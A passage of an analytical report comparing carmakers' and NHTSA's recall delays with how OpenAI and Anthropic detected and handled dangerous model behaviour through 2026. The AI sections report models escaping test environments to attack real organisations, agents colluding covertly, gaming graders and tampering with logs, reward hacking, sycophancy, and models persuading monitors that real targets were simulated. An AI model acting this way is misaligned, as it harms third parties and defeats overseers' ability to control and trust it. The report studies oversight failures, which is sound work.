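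GM took a long time to decide here too, but without the secrecy of the ignition case. It argued publicly, through a legal procedure, and gave the regulator evidence to examine. Its argument had some merit, because the inflators in its trucks had not ruptured, while other Takata inflators had. But the danger came mainly from age, so the lack of ruptures in fairly new trucks could not prove the inflators safe. NHTSA shares the blame for the delay because it took four years to answer.

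Hyundai and Kia delayed recalls even during the publicity about GM. Both used the Theta II engine, which could seize while a car was moving. Hyundai recalled about 470,000 cars in September 2015 but left out later models, and Kia recalled none until March 2017. By then, Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, had taken internal documents to NHTSA. In November 2020 the two companies agreed to penalties of up to $210 million for recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and for inaccurate reporting.

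| Firm | Cash paid | To be spent on safety improvements | Due only if the firm broke the agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | $54 million | $40 million | $46 million | $140 million |
| Kia | $27 million | $16 million | $27 million | $70 million |

A year later NHTSA paid Kim more than $24 million, its first whistleblower award. The award was 30 percent of the $81 million in cash, the highest share the law allows. The case is good evidence that an insider can speed up disclosure, but weaker evidence that rewards prompt insiders to come forward, because Kim did so before anyone had received one and waited about five years for the money.

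In 2024, NHTSA penalized Ford $165 million for delaying a recall over rearview cameras, which showed that the agency would punish a delay far shorter than GM's. Ford paid $65 million in cash and had to spend $45 million on better data analysis and testing, while NHTSA deferred the remaining $55 million. The agency also required Ford to review three years of recalls and widen any that had covered too few cars.

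Improvements that carmakers are forced to make may not last. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), also summarized by Damavandi and Astvansh, examined 2,287 recalls from 1966 to 1999. Carmakers that had made more voluntary recalls later faced fewer involuntary ones, but past involuntary recalls had no such effect. Carmakers may learn more from recalls they choose to make, although those that made more of them may already have been better run.

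### A supplier that refused

In 2015, NHTSA began investigating ruptures of inflators made by ARC Automotive, an American company. In April 2023, it asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators. By then the agency had linked the ruptures to two deaths and at least seven injuries in the United States and Canada. ARC refused, saying that the ruptures were isolated manufacturing faults and did not prove a defect in the inflators as a whole.

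ARC had a stronger case against a recall than Takata did. Nobody had shown that ARC falsified its tests, and only a handful of inflators had ruptured among tens of millions. But a rupture can kill someone in a crash that would otherwise cause minor injuries, and drivers cannot tell which inflators are faulty. After an ARC inflator ruptured in March 2023, GM recalled nearly a million SUVs with ARC inflators that May, without waiting for ARC to agree.

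NHTSA issued an initial decision in September 2023 that about 52 million inflators were defective, and largely reaffirmed it the following summer. It still had to reach a final decision before it could order a recall. A carmaker or supplier that disputes a defect can therefore delay a recall for years without hiding anything.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

GM treated loss of power very differently in 2025 than in 2005, when its staff called the Cobalt's stalls a matter of convenience. In January 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into GM's 6.2-liter V8 engines after 39 complaints of failures. In April, GM recalled about 600,000 trucks and SUVs in the United States and accepted that an engine failing on the road raised the risk of a crash.

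The case was less encouraging in that GM counted more than 28,000 complaints and field reports about the engines, several hundred times as many as NHTSA had when it opened the investigation. That gap is extreme, but carmakers usually know more than NHTSA does. Damavandi and Astvansh found that when NHTSA opened an investigation, it had 44 complaints on average, while the manufacturer had 222.

Ford issued more recalls in 2025 than any carmaker had in a single year before. Audacy's *Vehicle Recalls Exposed* described one recall of more than a million vehicles over rearview cameras whose image could freeze, lag or disappear. The same kind of fault had led to the 2024 penalty. Poor quality, the review that NHTSA had ordered and quicker reporting by Ford probably all contributed to the surge.

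Ford was also announcing faults before it could repair them. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 45 recent recalls that, as of February 2026, had gone more than 60 days without a remedy, and 17 of them were Ford's. Owners dislike such notices but can take precautions once they have them. In 2013, GM delayed its announcement partly because it had no parts ready.

Other carmakers besides Ford also announce recalls before the repair is ready. Nearly half of the vehicles recalled between 2021 and 2025 were in recalls whose final remedy took more than two months to arrive. Some owners lose interest when a recall is announced early. *Is Time of the Essence?*, a study of 1,221 recalls, found that owners were more likely to get the repair when the carmaker told them promptly that it was available.

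Honda and Toyota's November 2026 recall of Takata inflators is the best recent example of early action, as it came before any of the recalled inflators had burst. But the two carmakers had two decades of experience with a closely related failure, and a firm facing a new kind of fault has no such experience.

### NHTSA's own delays

NHTSA also reformed its process. After the critical 2015 audit, it gave its staff six weeks to decide whether to open an investigation. If they miss that deadline, the case automatically goes on the agenda of the next panel meeting, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). This is a sensible answer to decision delay, since an issue can no longer disappear because nobody takes it up. The agency also made timeliness part of its division chiefs' performance reviews.

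Investigations remained slow once opened. NHTSA's targets are 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and about a year for an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage that may follow. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Ensure NHTSA’s Full Implementation* (2016) examined 33 investigations that had missed these targets. Staff had promised to record a reason for each delay but had not done so for 23 of them.

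*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (Pouliott, 2023), an audit by the same office, found little improvement. 26 of 27 sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed their targets, as did seven of eight from 2021.

| Type of investigation | Target | Average time open, 2018–2019 sample | Average time open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
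| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |
| Petition from the public | 120 days | 339 days | 175 days (one case) |

The improvement in the last column may not be real, because the newer cases had had less time to become late. When the auditors counted, half of the 2021 investigations and 11 of the 27 earlier ones were still open.

More staff did not lead to more investigations. The defects office grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 before. Staff blamed the volume of correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers, layers of internal approval and the time managers needed to word rejections of petitions tactfully. Most of the agency's work, though, happens before a formal investigation, and carmakers often agree to a recall at that stage. But Pouliott also found that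 41 percent of the records of possible defects lacked the score meant to show which were most urgent.

According to Automotive Fleet, auditors reported in 2018 that NHTSA was also slow to investigate complaints about Takata, and that this may have delayed the expansion of those recalls. By 2026, NHTSA still had not fixed every weakness behind the Cobalt failure. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that the agency could still improve how its special crash investigations collect data. That program produced the 2007 report that named the ignition switch as a possible cause.

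### More recalls, but are they earlier?

The number of recalls has risen. The table uses NHTSA's annual figures for vehicles and leaves out tires, child seats and separate equipment. It shows 2014 to 2016 separately because the GM and Takata recalls raised the totals for those years. NHTSA labels recalls "influenced" when it prompted them, for example through an investigation.

| Period | Recalls a year | Vehicles recalled a year | Share of recalls that NHTSA influenced | Share of recalled vehicles in those recalls |
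|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | 585 | 15.7 million | 26% | 50% |
| 2014–2016 | 851 | 50.0 million | 10% | 43% |
| 2017–2025 | 893 | 31.6 million | 5% | 34% |

Minor faults cannot easily explain the whole increase. About three quarters of the increase between the first and last periods came from recalls for safety defects, rather than for breaches of federal safety standards, which can be as technical as a misprinted label. The average recall also grew, from about 27,000 vehicles to 35,000. NHTSA's figures do not show how dangerous each defect was, so part of the rise may still come from less serious faults that carmakers once handled with a service bulletin. Recalls have also become cheaper. Between 2021 and 2025, carmakers could repair about 21 million recalled vehicles wholly or partly with over-the-air software updates.

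The share of influenced recalls may have fallen because carmakers now act before NHTSA has to press them, or because NHTSA pressed less. By Damavandi and Astvansh's count, the agency opened 65 investigations in 2015, 28 in 2016 and 12 in 2020. But recalls without NHTSA's influence nearly doubled, from about 434 a year in the first period to 846 in the last. That fits Colak and Bray's view that carmakers have their own reasons to recall. The threat of larger fines and the memory of what GM paid may also have contributed.

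Carmakers still volunteer small recalls more readily than large ones. From 2017 to 2025, the average recall that NHTSA influenced covered about 226,000 vehicles, roughly nine times as many as the average recall it didn't influence. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, found a similar pattern among the six largest carmakers between 1980 and 1998, when the government tended to start the larger recalls and carmakers the inexpensive ones. The recalls that the government started were also less hazardous, which is reassuring. But a firm has most to gain from delaying an expensive recall, and NHTSA's role in those is growing again. In 2025 it influenced 102 vehicle recalls, up from 40 the year before, and they covered half of all the vehicles recalled.

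None of this evidence measures delay. A firm that doubles its recalls may be finding faults sooner, building worse cars, or finally reporting old problems. The studies described above don't compare carmakers' delays before and after the 2014 and 2015 reforms.

Even a good comparison could mislead at first, because a carmaker that starts acting sooner may also recall a backlog of old faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker recalls ten faults a year and takes 200 days over each. After a reform, it recalls ten new faults in 100 days each, and in the same year it recalls five old ones that it has known about for 1,500 days. Its average delay rises from 200 days to 567, although it now handles new faults twice as fast. GM's figures for 2014 would have this problem, and Ford's for 2025 may too.

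Recent years can also look better than they are, because the records omit faults that carmakers are still hiding. A fault discovered in 2022 is in the records if the carmaker issued a recall in 2024, but not if it will hide the fault until 2032. A fair test would group faults by year of discovery and measure what share led to a recall within, say, two years. That is difficult because there is no chronology for faults that never led to a recall. The penalties against Hyundai, Kia and Ford involve shorter delays than GM's, but a decade-long delay that began after the reforms of 2014 would only now be coming to light.

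## How have AI developers acted on evidence of danger so far?

AI developers have usually acted within days of understanding that a model had done something dangerous. They took much longer to notice it, sometimes months, because nobody had read the records that contained the evidence. Most of the known dates come from the developers themselves, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

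### What an evaluation is, and who reads the results

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run many of these tests themselves before they release a model, and publish the main results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests of specific risks, such as cheating on tasks, and includes the company's first detailed assessment of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's makers intend.

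In one common cybersecurity test, called capture the flag, testers give the model a fictional target and ask it to break in and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off the safeguards that would block such an attack in the public product so they can measure what the underlying model can do. The test is therefore safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

Developers also rely on outsiders to test their models. Irregular, a private firm, ran the test environment from which Claude models reached real companies in 2026. Other testers include the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, an independent evaluation organization.

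Each test run produces a transcript of the model's actions and, usually, its written reasoning. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems took between 10 and 34 hours each, and developers produce far more transcripts than people could read. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before that summer it had usually checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had run. A developer can therefore hold evidence of danger for months before any employee sees it.

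### Why a result can be ambiguous

A model may look safe because its developer has not tested it enough. Suppose that it misbehaves in a fraction *r* of runs. The probability that *n* independent runs show nothing wrong is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

When Anthropic first searched its cybersecurity tests, it found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would show no break-ins 96 percent of the time. A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

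But the rate depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic later built a test that recreated some conditions of the break-ins, and one model, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. A few runs of that test would have revealed more than thousands of runs of the others. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

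A model may also recognize that it is in a test and behave differently. Anthropic tested a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime, according to the model's system card, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In many runs, the model wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic did not report the full results because it did not trust them to represent real behavior.

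When a model recognizes a test, bad results can be hard to interpret, as well as good ones. In the recreated exercise, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly writing that the setting was simulated. A developer can't easily tell from this whether a model would avoid such actions in the real world or justify them by calling the real world a simulation.

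A score can also fall near a danger threshold, a level of capability or misbehavior at which the developer has said it will add safeguards, hold back a model or stop. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success at a dangerous task, and a trial finds that the model multiplies their success by 1.8, with a margin of error of 0.5. The model may be above or below the threshold, so the developer has to decide whether it would rather risk taking precautions that aren't needed or failing to take ones that are.

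### The dates

The table uses the first event or test result that could have alerted the developer as the first evidence.

| Case | First evidence | Developer recognized the danger | First action | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT update that flattered users | Before April 25, 2025; exact date unknown | April 27, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | April 29, 2025 |
| Anthropic: possible weapons risk from Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | Not established at release | By May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |
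| Anthropic: break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August or early September 2026 | July 23, 2026, after signs of other cases | September 9, 2026 |
| Anthropic: cheating while training Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | August 31, 2026, at the latest |
| Anthropic: three other break-ins | April 2026 for the earliest | July 24, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | July 27 to the victims, July 30 to the public |
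| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | July 7, 2026, or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | July 21, 2026 |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | July 18, 2026 | Unknown; reportedly after mid-September | Unknown; announced October 9 | October 7 to police, October 9 to the public |
| Anthropic: biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Threshold judged not crossed, November 2026 | No threshold triggered | November 2026 |
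| Anthropic: delay to its next model | No triggering incident | Not applicable | By November 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 |

### Two decisions in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains the decision. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

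Most of this delay came from OpenAI's slowness to recognize the problem, because the testers' doubts were vague. They had noticed a change in tone but had not shown that it could hurt anyone. After the public release, OpenAI took about two days to see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update the next day. The episode is still a warning about metrics, because OpenAI discussed holding the update back but relied on the measurements it had, none of which tracked the change the testers had noticed.

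A month later, Anthropic faced a different kind of uncertainty, over whether Claude Opus 4 could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model crossed its danger threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced that it would release the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Some made the model harder to steal, and others blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests.

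This is the clearest case of a developer acting before it was sure of the danger. Anthropic could act on the ambiguous result because the precaution required fairly little sacrifice. It released the model on the day it announced the safeguards, and expected them to affect few ordinary users. The case is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the only adequate precaution were to keep a finished model off the market.

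### Break-ins that went unnoticed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. It notified Irregular and the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30.

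The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one incident, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and copied several hundred rows of data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. The two victims Anthropic could reach by July 30 had not noticed anything.

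Anthropic's decision delay was less than a day, and it told the victims three days after finding the incidents. Its recognition delay was much longer. Evidence of the earliest of the three incidents, which dated from April, had been in Anthropic's files for roughly three to four months. The company found it by looking after a competitor announced a similar problem, not through its own routine.

The first search was also incomplete. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had taken at least six months to recognize it. It published the case on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but does not say exactly when it found the case, so the disclosure delay could have been from a few days to over a month.

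### What Anthropic changed its mind about

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It argued that Claude had taken the real internet for part of the exercise, and that this was arguably a reasonable mistake. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

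The evidence for the new reading is fairly strong for Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task history, they were much more likely to judge the system real. Researchers also reran the incident from various points with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

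In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, an internal research version, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran that case, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The first reading was more favorable to Anthropic's product, and the company had reached it in about a week, relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic has since said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. A developer that discloses quickly will sometimes have to correct itself. Anthropic did so publicly within six weeks, which was better for outsiders than waiting until September to hear anything.

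Anthropic also conceded that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, although it had seen milder forms of both behaviors and described them in system cards. One set of its new monitors reads a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in tests.

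Almost all of this comes from Anthropic. The victims have not published their own accounts, and the company chose which transcript to release in full. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute independently reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

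### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them.

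Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip 81 days after its model sent it to Philadelphia police. The police called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026). Most of the delay was probably in detection. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). If so, detection took at least 62 of the 81 days and disclosure at most 19. This split relies on a secondhand report, because Anthropic has not given a precise date of discovery in the accounts published so far.

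The tip was one of several cases Anthropic made public on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check that judgement in most cases.

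*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company found these cases in a review it began in July and will keep the suspension in place until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents.

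The suspension was a strong response to cases that had done little harm, but it arguably came late. Anthropic had known since July 24 that models in its tests could reach and damage real systems. It paused its cybersecurity tests and hardened them before resuming, but some other evaluations kept live access for up to 11 more weeks. The company had a reason to treat these differently, since in September it still thought the worst behavior was unlikely unless someone had told the model to attack something. But in the October cases, milder versions arose in tasks as ordinary as filling in a form.

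### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Greenblatt and two METR employees examined the records and found that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

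OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, eight days after the end of the period that the investigators examined. The published summaries do not say when OpenAI discovered the attack, so it is unclear how much of that time it spent recognizing the problem and how much it spent deciding what to say. The first warning may also have come before July 7. METR's text, reprinted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, refers to earlier incidents during training and to a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, five agents got into the company's research computers on July 19, two days before the disclosure, and retrieved private grading code.

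METR's investigation is the best outside check on any of the 2026 cases. METR published it on August 26 and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows.

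OpenAI limited the scope to July 7 to 13, and the investigators mostly kept to it. They could therefore say a good deal about why the agents attacked but much less about when OpenAI could have known. The transcripts can also be unreliable. noze reports that 7 percent of those the investigators examined were spoofed, so a firm that relies on transcripts to learn what its agents did may read a false account.

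METR has since asked developers to keep systematic logs of such incidents and to let independent investigators examine the causes of the most serious ones, The Decoder reported. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. OpenAI disclosed six further reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in September.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

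The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the policy and the messages. Whoever is right, the dispute matters for disclosure. METR had depended on OpenAI's cooperation that summer, and employees who are unsure what they may tell an outside investigator will probably say less. Nobody has shown that the dismissals delayed news of any particular danger.

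### Acting without an incident

Developers have also changed course over problems that had not hurt anyone. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards in training without properly doing its tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" even when no one had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. It seems to have recognized the problem and decided what to do quickly, though the only account is its own.

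By spring, Anthropic's staff were creating training tasks faster than the company could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins. To test the effect of such faults, it trained a model on 80 tasks open to cheating. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems, which the company's public models did not do to the same degree.

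These steps caused real delays, but they were temporary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing some training and releases, but neither was stopping.

In November Anthropic concluded that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The company already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but doubted that tests against such thresholds would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

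That doubt is reasonable. A developer designs its tests around dangers it can already imagine, and Anthropic had just admitted that its audits missed the behavior behind the break-ins. But those audits looked for bad tendencies, while the biology tests measure ability, so the audits' failure does not prove that the biology tests are unreliable. No delay is visible in this case. If the judgement is wrong, a recognition delay has already begun, and nobody will be able to tell when it began until later evidence appears.

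On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

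Amodei's decision did not depend on proof that a particular model was dangerous, so a dispute over ambiguous test results could not delay it. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the pause. The benefit will therefore come mostly from what Anthropic's staff fix in those six weeks, and outsiders will need evidence of those fixes to judge whether the pause was worthwhile.

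## Which lessons carry over to AI developers, and which do not?

AI developers have so far taken longer to notice dangerous behavior in their models than to act on it. GM's delay looks similar if we accept the prosecutors' date for when the company understood the danger. But AI models differ from cars in ways that make some of the carmakers' lessons more urgent and others irrelevant.

### Who has compared AI with recalled products

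*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest comparison. Its title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. Carmakers then blamed crashes on reckless drivers, and Nader argued that car design mattered too. Kroll and colleagues review disasters such as the loss of Challenger and the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX-8, and argue that in such cases people knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting. They criticize AI developers for treating good test scores as proof of safety, because accidents often come from the way parts, people and incentives interact.

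The GM case supports much of this argument. The airbag module shut down as designed, and the danger came from combining it with a loose ignition switch. The Takata case fits less well because Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that people generally act in good faith, which would have been wrong about executives who deleted failed tests.

Other writers disagree about whether an AI model can be recalled at all. During the debate over a six-month pause in AI research, an article published by the Carnegie Council called for an immediate "product recall" of large language models until their makers could prove them safe. Hoque, in *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*, takes the opposite view and warns politicians against copying drug regulation. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 framework for responding to dangers that appear after a model's release, cites research on product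 recalls. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2024 essay by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, *What Auto Safety Teaches Us About AI Safety*. Researchers on AI regulation also look to nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

The comparisons below between GM or Takata and AI developers are inferences from the record of each, not findings by these writers.

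### Committees and first labels

At GM, three vice presidents could order a recall, but they could not vote on a case that staff never sent them. An AI developer can have the same problem if the people who read test results are not the people who can stop a release. Outsiders know little about who holds that power. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. The committee did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody has published what the committee knew about the tests that led to the attack.

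Committees explain little of the delay seen at AI developers so far. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review, and OpenAI started to undo its flattering update within about two days of releasing it. But pausing a test or restoring an older version of a chatbot is a fairly small sacrifice for a developer. GM also sent its dealers a notice quickly, and was slow only when the next step was a recall. No known case shows how long a developer would take to decide to withhold a finished model for months while its competitors sold theirs.

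The lesson about how a company first labels a problem carries over better. GM called the stalls a convenience problem in 2004 and kept that label for more than seven years. Anthropic first described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and changed its mind within six weeks. The first label may still have affected what the company did, since fixing the test environments would be enough if they were to blame. Anthropic left live web access in place for some other evaluations until October.

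AI developers also face a problem that GM did not, because a model can be the first to label its own behavior. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and some of Anthropic's automated monitors accepted this claim. A human reviewer with thousands of transcripts to read may also accept such claims. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone judge what the model did before reading its explanation.

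### Do the lawsuits reward looking?

GM's lawyers feared documents showing that the company knew of a danger. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have looked for the same kind of evidence.

| Suit | Main allegation | What it could teach a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven private suits, November 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings | A warning is costly if the firm overrides it |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company | The same |
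| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety | Reassuring the public is risky |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and missed signs that they had escaped | Both knowing and failing to look are risky |

According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs in the private suits say the warnings were about a "dangerously sycophantic" product. The Florida Attorney General made a similar claim about ignored experts. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the October suits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that these states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading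 age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face and brings claims under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. It also cites the company's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer's lawyer could draw the unfortunate lesson that companies should avoid counting such incidents, because a company without a count would have no number to admit.

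But the California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of not looking hard enough. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and by its own account learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later. If that is right, most of OpenAI's delay was in recognizing the problem. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major developer had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

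A developer's incentive to look depends on how likely others are to find out anyway. Let *a* be what a firm expects to pay if it finds a problem, fixes it and reports it. Let *b* be what it would pay if outsiders found the problem first, and *q* the chance that they do. Ignoring its records pays when

*a* > *q* × *b*.

If honesty would cost $10 million (*a*) and exposure $100 million (*b*), the firm gains by looking for problems only if the chance of exposure (*q*) is above 10 percent. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but two companies that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them. A firm that expects its victims to stay unaware has a financial reason not to search. Courts and legislators can change this by treating firms that report promptly more leniently, which lowers *a*, or by sending in outside inspectors, which raises *q*. Larger damages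 raise *b*, but they may also raise *a* if plaintiffs can use the firm's own search against it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses cases from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a firm that acts on the dangers it records, but GM's experience suggests that records can increase the liability of a firm that does nothing about them.

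### Who bears the doubt?

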